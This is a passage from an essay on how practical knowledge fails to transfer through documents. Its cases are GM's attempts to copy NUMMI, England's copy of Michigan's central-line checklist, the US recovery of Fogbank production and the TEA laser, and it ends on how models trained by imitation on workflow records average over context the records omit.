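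NUMMI addressed that fear in its 1985 union contract, which ruled out layoffs unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's survival. When poor sales slowed the line in 1987, the plant had 264 more workers than it needed, and managers assigned them to training, improvement projects and preparations for a new model. At GM, by contrast, a leaked 1984 memo suggested that the company planned to use its new language of teams and joint problem-solving to cut jobs.

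Helper and Henderson describe the cord as part of a relational contract, an understanding that nobody can fully spell out beforehand or verify afterwards, and that people keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. No manual can list every defect that justifies a pull. The worker has to trust the supervisor to help rather than punish, and the supervisor has to trust the worker not to use the cord to get a rest. The temptation to break this understanding can be strong, because stopping the line for a popular model may cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. At that rate, Convis's 30 minutes per shift would cost $300,000. NUMMI probably faced less temptation, since it was using only about 59 per cent of its capacity in 1988 and could make up lost cars later.

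Fear may have helped NUMMI as well. At the end of 1983, 40 per cent of the workers who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and some told Adler that they worried constantly about another closure. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, agreed that this had made people more receptive. But he said that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without improving, because their managers had not changed their approach.

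Suppliers and product design mattered a great deal to GM's overall decline. Purchased parts made up about 70 per cent of its costs and direct labour only 10 per cent. Helper and Henderson cite a study of suppliers that served both Toyota and American carmakers. From 1990 to 1996 these suppliers halved defects in the parts they made for Toyota, but cut them by only 26 per cent for their largest American customer. Parts affected quality at NUMMI too. Buyers reported 117 problems per 100 of its cars in 1989. The figure rose to 145 in 1990, after the plant switched to a new model with several new suppliers, and returned to 117 in 1991. On design, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* argues that NUMMI's workers would have looked much less productive if they had been assembling Volvos.

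Adler replies that the car's design alone cannot explain the results, because NUMMI came close to matching Takaoka. This argument is weak because Takaoka was building much the same car. Krafcik's adjusted hours are better evidence, though they may not account for everything that makes a car easy to build. In any case, parts and design can explain why GM's cars took longer to build and broke down more often, but not why its managers shouted at workers for pulling the cord.

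### How GM learned, and how much it had lost

GM did eventually learn from NUMMI. Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, credits knowledge from the plant with a key part in the company's steady gains in quality and productivity. With commitment from its leaders, GM assigned managers to the plant, organized visits, ran a technical liaison office and built a network to spread what they learned. Inkpen (2008) concludes that such systematic mechanisms can overcome causal ambiguity, and gives trial and error as a second explanation.

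Helper and Henderson are less impressed by GM's pace. They report that GM did not have a production system with most of Toyota's practices in place company-wide until well into the 2000s. The system spread largely through managers who had trained at NUMMI or at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company. It came too late for GM, whose share of the American market, by their figures, fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. NUMMI built its last car on 1 April 2010. Toyota's *On Completion of Production at NUMMI* (2010) gives its total output as nearly eight million vehicles.

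Lost knowledge explains GM's first attempts fairly well, because the vice president who ordered the photographs did not know what he was trying to copy. It explains the later delay less well, because by 1991 researchers had published detailed accounts of Toyota's methods, one of them with GM's help. The methods spread slowly, through experienced managers, which suggests that those accounts left something out. But a manager from NUMMI brings a plant both practice in responding when the cord is pulled and the authority to promise that nobody will suffer for pulling it. Helper and Henderson concede that it is hard to separate the failure to communicate the new understanding from the failure to make people believe in it.

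Larry Spiegel's career allows a rough comparison between two GM plants. He had worked at NUMMI before he helped launch the system at Van Nuys, so that plant had someone who had seen the whole routine. In 1996 he took over GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, after serious quality problems. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog and was then an engineer there, recalls that Spiegel told the assembled staff that the days of blaming the workers were over, and that the plant made a lot of progress under him. Graban admired Spiegel and gives no figures, and the two plants differed in many ways. Still, Spiegel presumably knew at least as much about Toyota's methods at Van Nuys as he did at Livonia. At Van Nuys, a quarter of the workforce stood to lose their jobs if he succeeded.

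## English intensive care units: copying Michigan's infection checklist

Toyota's cord let workers stop an assembly line. In 2004 a group of Michigan hospitals began to give nurses a similar power over doctors who were inserting central lines, narrow tubes that run into a large vein and end close to the heart. Intensive care patients get drugs and fluids through these lines, but bacteria and fungi can enter the blood the same way and cause dangerous infections. The Michigan programme, known as Keystone, asked a nurse to watch each insertion and to stop the doctor if necessary. The nurse worked from a checklist of five practices:

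1. Clean the hands properly.
2. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
3. Use full barriers against germs, such as a gown, gloves and sterile drapes.
4. Choose the subclavian vein, under the collarbone, where possible.
5. Take out any line that the patient no longer needs.

Keystone eventually covered 103 intensive care units. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) recounts the results that the programme's leaders published in 2006. At the start, units reported an average of 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days (a catheter day is one patient with a catheter in place for one day). The average fell to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so by then at least half the units were reporting no infections. Popular accounts credited the checklist, and hospitals in other countries set out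 to copy it.

### What the Michigan protocol left out

Nobody studied Keystone from the inside while it was running, because the funding did not cover this. Three social scientists therefore reconstructed the project afterwards with two of its leaders, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost. They compared the original study protocol with what the leaders remembered doing, and used general social theory to explain why Keystone might have worked. They concluded that the checklist was a small part of a much larger social effort.

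Much of that effort went into building a network of peers. Hundreds of people joined weekly conference calls in the first weeks, and up to 500 attended residential workshops every six months. The visiting teams gradually took over most of the agenda and discussed problems such as colleagues who refused to follow the rules. Units also sent their infection counts every month and saw how their rate compared with the rest. If a unit stopped sending data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive.

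The nurses' authority needed support too. Some nurses feared that doctors would respond angrily, and some doctors feared looking stupid in front of colleagues. The leaders told nurses to call them if a doctor would not stop. No nurse called, but several reported that the threat had been enough. Some doctors did call, to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among nurses.

The protocol did not mention the telephone offer, the calls to chief executives, the cocktail hour at the workshops, or the charts of infection-free weeks that units put up on their walls. All of these emerged as the programme went on. The protocol did include a standard method of improvement by small trial cycles, which the leaders never promoted. A hospital that copied the protocol faithfully would have missed those four practices and adopted a method that Michigan did not use.

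Most of these omissions were unwritten knowledge. Pronovost could have described the telephone offer in a sentence, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues point out that medical journals encourage sparse descriptions of this kind of work. The leaders had not noticed other parts. They had thought of the checklist as a reminder until the later discussions, when they came to see it as a ritual that changed what nurses and doctors expected of each other.

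This account is plausible, but people with a stake in the programme helped to write it after the programme had succeeded, and the group describes its conclusions as well-informed hypotheses. The timing also counts against some of the details. About 85 per cent of the total fall in the average rate came in the first three months, before the leaders started handing out wristbands and T-shirts at the second workshop. These may have helped to keep rates low, but they cannot have started the fall. The early calls, the data and the nurses' new role are more plausible causes.

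### A fall that had already begun

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran England's version, called Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. Some 223 units took part, and 215 of them (196 adult and 19 paediatric) sent in at least some data. In the adult units, the average rate fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last, which was close to Michigan's rate.

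However, the agency had started the units in four clusters, one after another, so the units that joined late can be compared with those that joined early. Each cluster had one training event on collecting data and a later one on preventing infections. Each new cluster started with an infection rate close to the one that the previous cluster had reached after its training. If the programme had caused the fall, the later clusters should have started with rates near 3.7, because they had not yet been trained. Rates also fell no faster after the training on prevention than before it.

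Some patients arrive in intensive care already infected from a line inserted elsewhere. Matching Michigan did nothing about those lines, yet these infections fell in step with the ones that patients caught in intensive care. This also suggests that something was lowering infections throughout English hospitals, and the programme's own contribution is hard to find.

That contribution may have been more than zero. The waiting units were poor controls, because the agency had put the recommended practices on a public website at the start and many staff already knew about Michigan. Some may also have tried harder because their turn was coming. No one counted the days that patients outside intensive care spent with lines, so the parallel fall in infections there may partly reflect fewer lines. The results are evidence against a strong effect on top of the existing trend, but a modest one could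 have gone undetected.

### What reached the English units

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, had the advantage of watching while the English programme was running. They spent about 910 hours in 19 adult units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 members of staff. The five practices had crossed the Atlantic almost unchanged. The organization around them had not:

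| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Opening weeks | Weekly conference calls for all units | Training in data collection |
| Meetings | Everyone together every six months, for up to two days | Two events for each cluster, each lasting a day or less |
| Contact between meetings | Regular calls with 100 to 200 people | Calls that the agency dropped after poor attendance, and thinly attended online seminars |
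| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Whomever the unit chose |

After the training, staff from different English units never met again. Nearly everyone the researchers spoke to believed their own unit's way of doing things was normal, and they had little chance to find out otherwise.

Only eight of the 17 units understood that the checklist was for use during the insertion. Others treated it as a form for checking standards afterwards, and only two units consistently used it as intended. A form that a doctor ticked an hour later looks the same as one that a nurse ticked at the bedside, but a nurse can stop an insertion only while it is happening. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which draws on the same fieldwork, confirms that the English checklist was also meant to help staff challenge poor practice. Staff in some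 units would have needed that help. One junior doctor told the researchers about inserting lines with "just a pair of gloves" because the consultant, the senior doctor in charge, did it that way and would allow no other.

Earlier campaigns also affected how staff saw the programme. The Department of Health had been promoting almost the same practices since 2007, after years of compulsory reporting of hospital infections and new powers for inspectors. One consultant thought that wearing a hat was the only new requirement in Matching Michigan. Many staff remembered the earlier campaigns as harsh, and some suspected that managers would use the new data to shame them. Others were offended by the suggestion that they had a problem, and in one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

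Dixon-Woods and colleagues sorted the 17 units by how much the staff credited the programme. In eleven, staff gave it little or no credit. In five, they said it had boosted work they were already doing, and some local leaders had used it to get equipment or win over reluctant colleagues. Staff in the remaining unit described a transformation. They had assumed their infection rate was fine until they measured it and found it was high. A young consultant then built a team of doctors and nurses, and picked senior nurses who would feel confident enough to interrupt as the observers. The consultant had them watch the consultants too, and infections fell to zero.

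The categories record what staff gave the programme credit for and are little guide to how well they looked after their patients, so the results do not amount to one success and 11 failures. The researchers saw staff use the recommended practices widely, though not always consistently, in all 19 units, including the two that had stayed out of the programme. Hand-washing was good and chlorhexidine use was routine. Many of the 11 had learned the same things earlier from somebody else.

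### How each unit counted an infection

All these rates depend on staff deciding that a patient has an infection and that the line caused it. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) studied how the 17 units made those decisions. Every unit had received the same written definitions, but staff applied them differently and to different evidence.

The programme allowed two definitions of infection, described in *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods 2013). For a "catheter-related" infection, a laboratory had to find the same microbe in two blood samples, one taken through the catheter and one from elsewhere in the body, and measure how much of it each contained. Many English laboratories were not equipped to do this. A "catheter-associated" infection required only one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the catheter was the source. Two-thirds of the reported infections were counted under this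 looser definition.

Doctors also differed in how readily they sent blood to the laboratory. The programme's organizers checked 17 units and found that the number of blood tests ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 per 100 patient days. A unit that seldom tests will miss infections however carefully it reads its results. In the same check, outside reviewers examined how staff had classified 177 patients with positive tests. They agreed with the unit in 94 per cent of cases, but nearly all of those were patients whose infections were unrelated to the line. The units had attributed 17 infections to lines. The reviewers rejected three of these and added seven that the units had missed, for a total of 21.

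Units also disagreed about which patients to count. Some left out patients at low risk, such as those who had a line for a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after a complex operation. Two units that each had two infections in 1,000 catheter days could therefore report different rates. If the first excluded 200 days from low-risk patients, none of whom became infected, it would report 2.5 infections per 1,000 days. If the second excluded 100 days from complicated patients, one of whom became infected, it would report 1.1 and appear more than twice as safe on a league table.

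Even with laboratory results, a ranking can depend on the choice of measure. *Variations in catheter-related bloodstream infections rates based on local practices* gives figures for three intensive care units that sent the tips of used catheters for testing. Unit B looks worse than unit C when measured by the share of tips with microbes, which was 12 per cent in B and 7 per cent in C. But C tested 82 tips per 1,000 patient days and B only 31, so C had more positive tips per 1,000 patient days, about 5.5 compared with 3.7 in B.

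The researchers had wondered whether staff were manipulating the figures, but found little or no sign of it. Hardly anything was concealed, in the sense used for the lamp shop. The distortions came from unwritten local habits that each unit took for granted, and they would also affect any model trained on such hospital records. Concealment may be more common elsewhere. The agency here had promised to use the data only for learning, and staff have more reason to adjust a number in their favour when their hospital's income depends on it. *Lining Up* (2013), a report on the research by the Health Foundation, the charity that funded it, advised policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to figures of this kind.

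Health services have since tried to make infection counts more uniform. England set up a standard national system for recording infections in critical care, partly in response to the variation that Matching Michigan had exposed, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*. Switzerland went further and introduced fully automated counting. *First results of a national deployment* gives its rules, including that an infection still counts for 48 hours after a line is removed. Software can apply such a rule identically in every hospital, but only after someone has decided to take a blood sample.

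These differences make it unwise to rank units against one another. They distort the national trend less, because a habit that stays the same affects the first and last counts alike. But if units changed their habits during the programme, for instance by becoming stricter about what they called a line infection, part of the fall could be an artefact, though nobody can say how much.

### Other explanations for the English result

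Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that the English programme reproduced Michigan's components without the mechanisms that made them work, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They lean somewhat towards treating the programme as a repeat of General Motors and the cord, in which England copied the checklist, lost the peer network and the nurses' authority, and gained nothing.

English units had less room to improve. Their infection rate started at 3.7, less than half of Michigan's 7.7, and in any given month almost two-thirds of them reported no infections. Years of government targets, which many doctors resented, seem to have already spread much the same habits that Michigan spread through workshops and persuasion. If so, the network was one way of getting people to follow the five practices, and a country that already had another way would gain little from copying it.

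Michigan's own success is also less certain than its fame suggests. The 2006 study had no comparison group, and these infections had been declining since about 1990. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that a Spanish programme, which began in 192 units in 2009, halved the risk in 18 months. England's rate fell at a similar pace, and most of that fall might have happened without the programme. A fall of that size is therefore weak evidence that a programme worked unless there are also data from hospitals without it.

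The transformed unit is the best English evidence for the social explanation, because its staff had known the right practices for some time but adopted them only after a determined consultant and a group of nurses took charge. The unit also had a high infection rate at the start, and so a lot of room to improve. With only one such case, nobody can tell how much the leadership mattered compared with the high starting rate. The researchers visited each unit for a limited time and did not formally audit its practices. One of them, Julian Bion, was also the English programme's senior clinical lead.

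Later studies with comparison groups give firmer evidence for the Michigan programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite one that found a fall in hospital deaths at 95 Keystone hospitals relative to 364 others nearby, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. They also cite a randomised trial outside Michigan, in which infections fell by more than the general downward trend in hospitals that used the programme. Because those hospitals received the programme as a package, the trial is good evidence that the package can work but doesn't show which parts are responsible.

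## Fogbank and the TEA laser: rebuilding a process from documents

In 2000 the United States government set out to reproduce its own process for making Fogbank, the code name of a material used in some American nuclear warheads. The process no longer ran anywhere, so the government could not call a working site for advice, as English hospitals could have called Michigan to ask how it had cut its infections. Fogbank's composition and manufacture are secret, but the government has published a good deal about how it lost the ability to make the material and got it back.

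### A year late and $69 million over budget

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed Fogbank to extend the life of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the original makers had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had since retired or left. Only a pilot plant for small test quantities remained.

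At the start, NNSA counted Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material, but it did none of these properly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980s | The original staff make Fogbank |
| 1990s | The production plant closes |
| 2000 | NNSA starts the W76 programme, considers a substitute and drops the idea |
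| 2003 | Pilot-plant trials stop because other warheads need the money; some resume in 2004 |
| March 2005 | The new plant should open, but starts about a year late |
| March 2007 | NNSA finds problems in the final batches and returns to the idea of a substitute |
| September 2007 | The first refurbished warhead is due, but isn't ready |
| Spring 2008 | NNSA begins to produce usable Fogbank |
| September 2008 | NNSA completes the first refurbished warhead |

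After the bad batches, NNSA launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but NNSA still missed the 2007 date. The $69 million overrun consisted of $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million, just over a third of the total, for keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

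GAO puts most of the blame on management. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to prepare the new plant, NNSA and the contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction. GAO notes that the plant and the warhead were each about a year late. The later dates fit this explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reports NNSA's statement that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about two years after the plant opened. NNSA had expected the relearning to take that long. If the plant had opened on time, recovering the missing knowledge might still have taken two years, but without delaying the warhead.

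NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000 partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. NNSA itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Its better reasons were that computer simulations could not yet show that a substitute would behave in exactly the same way, and that the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. The Navy's preference resembles Intel's policy on wall paint. The old tests were evidence about the original Fogbank, including any features that nobody had thought to write down.

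### The limit with no lower end

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the W76's nuclear components, described the technical side in an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* gives the article's title as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, NNSA reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original staff were no longer available. The reconstructed process ran, but the material was not good enough.

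The trouble came from a modern cleaning step that the original process had not included. It removed most of an impurity that the material's quality turned out to depend on. *Irreproducible chemistry results and unknowable secrets* (Chemjobber, 2011) reprints the key passages from Los Alamos, which describe the original process as "unknowingly based" on something that happened to be present. Later stages of production had also come to rely on its effects without the first makers knowing. Microsoft (2016) uses the episode to warn software developers that documentation "can't catch everything".

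The old specification set only a maximum for the impurity. Less impurity usually means a better product, so nobody had seen a reason to set a minimum, and a batch with almost none would have passed. Office rules can have the same defect. If the lamp shop limited clerks to ten minutes on the telephone per refund, an agent that never rang the warehouse would comply, and the shop would start refunding lamps that had not come back.

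The retired staff could not have supplied the missing fact in interviews, because they did not know it. If asked about impurities, they would probably have said that fewer were better. On a tour of the new plant, one of them might have remarked that nobody used to clean the material so thoroughly. That would have been a useful clue, but the building, equipment and safety requirements were also new, and a visitor could have pointed out dozens of differences, with nothing to show which one mattered. A complete log of the old staff's daily work would have had the same weakness.

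Starting from the failure, the investigators compared impurity levels in the new process with historical values and found that some were now much lower. Laboratory data showed that one of these impurities affected the quality of the material. The investigators then checked the original development records and found that the later stages had implicitly depended on it.

The old papers helped once somebody knew what to look for. The original staff had presumably measured the impurity to keep it below a limit, and two decades later their figures helped to show that there was too little of it. The problem would have been much harder to solve if an archivist had kept only the instructions and thrown away the routine measurements. This is a good reason to keep measurements in a workflow log even when nobody can say what they are for.

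Chemjobber expected the story to sound familiar to most chemists. One reader replied with a list of reactions that supposedly depend on details like the colour of a stopper or the shape of a stirring bar.

### As good as the original, or better

In August 2009 NNSA published a set of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in full. The agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, but admitted the loss of experienced staff had made the work harder. It described the new product as "as good as, if not better than, the original".

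GAO, by contrast, wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge" of how to make the material. GAO is right about the missing records and staff, but NNSA's predecessors never knew the most important fact, so NNSA could not have lost it. The title "Lost Knowledge Regained" is slightly misleading for the same reason.

The new team understands the impurity's role better than the old team did. It controls the impurity deliberately instead of relying on luck, and it can write down why, so the next people to restart production will have better instructions. But investigators found this condition only after a change in the process disturbed it, so any other condition that stayed the same by chance in both plants could still be missing from the documents.

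Outsiders cannot check whether the new Fogbank is better. NNSA's evidence is that it meets its design requirements, but a requirement with no lower limit had been part of the problem. The agency also had a reason to sound reassuring. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, recalls that supporters of new warhead designs had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the country could not maintain its old warheads for ever. The group took the recovery as proof that existing programmes were sufficient and that the problem had needed only some emphasis. That understates the difficulty, since even Code Blue missed its deadline. TWZ reports that a GAO director mentioned Fogbank in 2020 when warning Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced on a large scale since 1993.

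### Twelve laboratories and one laser

NNSA had no working plant to consult, whereas the laboratories studied in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) could both read about a new device and visit people who had built one. Collins found the subject in 1970 while wandering around the University of Essex's laboratories looking for a master's thesis topic, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

The device was the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Electricity has to pass evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures it tends to jump across as a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem with electrical pulses too short for a spark to form. Origin had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser was not large or especially expensive, costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone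 who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded with written sources alone, even when these included drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Of the twelve transfers that Collins traced, four involved somebody moving temporarily to another laboratory.

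This result is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it looks, because the articles were incomplete on purpose. A scientist at Origin told Collins that an article should prove that its authors had built the laser but contain "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Readers may therefore have failed because they lacked facts the authors could easily have printed, and a telephone call may have helped simply by supplying them. A complete article would be a fairer test, and one did appear, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. When members of an American university laboratory set out to follow it, they first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

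Collins has better evidence in the failed attempts to learn through intermediaries. Two people described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and neither attempt worked. Such intermediaries would have passed on the facts without the practical skill. These are only two cases, but they fit the rest of the pattern, since every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser of its own.

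Even these laboratories did not fully understand what they had built. One builder gave Collins four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. A member of Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer, a part people then considered insignificant. The member said that only previous experience had made it possible to notice this. A British group outside the study built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up.

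The source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, the metal parts that carry the current into the gas, and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One laboratory found the machining impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly into shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The laser builders had added an unnecessary requirement, while the Fogbank specification had lacked a necessary one. In each case, only a departure from past practice revealed the mistake.

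Contact helped despite this ignorance because visitors could ring or visit again after a failed attempt, now with a specific fault to ask about. They could also pick up useful habits without realising it. In the sapphire study, Collins gives the example of Stradivari's apprentices, who adopted his violin varnish long before anyone recognised its importance. NNSA had no such master to copy and had to rely on experiments and old figures.

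### What nobody knew and what people kept to themselves

| What was missing | Who knew it at first | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Fogbank needed some of the impurity | Nobody | Bad batches, then a comparison with old measurements |
| The transformer affected the laser | Apparently nobody | An experienced builder looked at another laboratory's laser |
| The electrodes did not have to be precise | Apparently nobody | Two laboratories made rough ones that worked |
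| Practical details left out of articles | The authors | Visits, calls and well-chosen questions |

A skilled interviewer could have recovered the details in the last row, but no others. No laboratory refused visitors outright, and nearly all said anyone was welcome to look around. But some showed only part of their equipment, and others answered every question without volunteering anything. One scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The British universities were competing for grants and feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas. A British defence laboratory was much more open, apparently because it was too far ahead to feel threatened.

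For the other three rows, the people with the knowledge first had to acquire it, through a failure, a rough substitute or a look at somebody else's machine, and could then keep it to themselves. The British laboratory with the filed electrodes could have saved the one struggling with the equations about six months and £2,000, but the two did not cooperate. Collins later told one laboratory about another's progress to see what would happen, and the laboratory he told made no attempt to get in touch.

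## Invoices and pneumonia records: what a model learns when the reason is missing

The makers of the new Fogbank knew their documents lacked something because the material failed its tests. A model trained on records can have as large a gap and still pass its tests, because developers usually test it on more records of the same kind. In the mid-1990s a large research project trained several accurate models in this way and considered using them to decide which pneumonia patients should go to hospital.

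### Asthma and the risk of death

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict each pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The paper also reanalyses one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. One of the project's methods produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

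Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than average, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. The dataset recorded 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and X-ray findings, but not the care that followed.

If *c* stands for the care a patient receives, the risk that the model learned is an average over the kinds of care:

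$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{asthma})\, P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, c)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia die if treated in intensive care and 30 per cent die if sent home, and that doctors send 95 per cent of them to intensive care. Their average death rate, and so their predicted risk, is then 6.25 per cent, which looks safe. If a hospital trusted this prediction and sent every asthmatic home, it would remove the intensive care that had kept the average low, and their death rate would rise to 30 per cent.

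To decide where to treat asthmatics, a hospital needs to know how many would die if it sent them home. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives two reasons why records may not contain such an answer, however many there are. People may never have taken the action, or something unrecorded may have influenced both the action and the result. The pneumonia records probably had both problems, since few asthmatics went home and those few may have looked unusually well.

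In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the same model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, out of all pairs of one patient who had died and one who had survived, a network gave the higher risk to the patient who had died in 86 per cent. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did so in 77 per cent. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the number attached to asthma and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthmatics. But they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of the same kind, perhaps about pregnant women, and nobody could inspect the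 networks to check.

The worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, and it rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk than average. They suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

These models predicted what would happen to patients. A model trained instead to imitate the doctors would probably have done better with the asthmatics, because the asthma was in the record and the doctors had acted on it. Imitation training has trouble when people acted on knowledge that the record leaves out.

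### Four hundred invoices that do not match

In a constructed example, a company's workflow log covers 10,000 supplier invoices. Under the written procedure, clerks should pay an invoice if it matches the purchase order and hold it if it doesn't. The clerks pay the 9,600 that match. For each of the other 400, a clerk calls the colleague who placed the order, but the log doesn't record the call. In 100 cases the colleague confirms having agreed to the change, perhaps to a more expensive part because the usual one had run out, and the clerk pays. In the other 300 the colleague doesn't know about the change, and the clerk holds the invoice. The 100 payments are exceptions to the written procedure, made because holding those invoices would leave suppliers unpaid for goods the company had agreed to buy.

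A developer now trains a model on the log by behavioural cloning. Let *q* be the probability that the clone gives to paying a mismatched invoice. For these 400 invoices, the sum that training maximises is

$$100 \log q + 300 \log (1-q)$$

The slope is zero at the maximum, so 100/*q* equals 300/(1 − *q*), and *q* is 0.25. The clone has learned that a mismatched invoice has a 25 per cent chance of payment.

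The same reasoning works for any record *o*, action *a* and hidden context *z*. Training on enough data brings the clone to the proportion of people who took action *a* when the record looked like *o*, and that proportion is an average over the contexts the log left out:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = P(a \mid o) = \sum_z P(z \mid o)\, P(a \mid o, z)$$

For the invoices, *z* is the colleague's answer. Clerks always pay when the answer is yes, which happens a quarter of the time, and never pay when it is no. The sum is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.25 again. Each clerk was certain after the call, but the clone has blended the two certain decisions into one uncertain one.

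*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula of this form for tasks with many steps. Yu proves that a model with unlimited data and perfect training still learns *P*(*a* | *o*), and that a more sophisticated design doesn't change this. Some newer models first predict what will happen next and then choose an action to match. If they learn from the same records and act by sampling from what they have learned, they choose each action with the same probability as a plain clone.

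The developer still has to decide how the agent should act on the 25 per cent. Suppose the next 10,000 invoices are just like the first 10,000. If the agent always takes the likelier action, it pays the 9,600 and holds all 400. It then agrees with the clerks 99 per cent of the time but gets all 100 exceptions wrong. A developer who looked only at overall agreement would have little reason to investigate.

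The agent could instead sample, paying each mismatched invoice with a probability of 25 per cent. It would then pay about 75 of the 300 that clerks would have held, and hold about 75 of the 100 that they would have paid. That is an expected 150 errors, or 98.5 per cent agreement. A manager who watched only the totals would not notice these errors, because the agent would pay about as many mismatched invoices as the clerks did. Sampling is probably the worse choice here, since a supplier who is paid late can still be paid, while money sent to the wrong firm may be impossible to recover.

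### What the telephone call is worth

Information theory can put a number on the gap. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For a mismatched invoice, the uncertainty about the clerk's action is

$$-0.25 \log_2 0.25 - 0.75 \log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

which is not far from a coin toss. Somebody who has heard the telephone call has no uncertainty left. The difference is the mutual information between the action and the hidden context, given the record:

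$$I(A;Z \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, Z)$$

Here it is 0.81 − 0, or 0.81 bits per mismatched invoice. If both are trained as well as possible, the clone's average loss, measured in bits, is higher by this same amount than that of a model given the answer to the call. Yu uses the same identity with a different unknown, the future that follows the action, to explain why actions are easier to guess with hindsight.

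More data of the same kind does not reduce this loss. With 400 mismatched invoices, the clone's estimate of the chance, 25 per cent, has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A hundred times as many invoices would cut the error to about 0.2 points but would not help the clone tell which ones to pay.

Adding a column to the records can reduce the clone's errors even when adding more rows would not. Suppose one supplier sent 100 of the mismatched invoices and clerks paid 80 of them, but only 20 of the other 300. A clone that is given the supplier's name can pay everything from that supplier and hold the rest. It makes 40 errors instead of 100, and the average loss falls to about 0.45 bits. But 20 of those errors are now payments that clerks would have refused, and the supplier's name only stands in for the call. If the supplier changes its sales staff and starts adding charges that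 nobody agreed to, the clone will keep paying them.

### Clues that depend on the clerk

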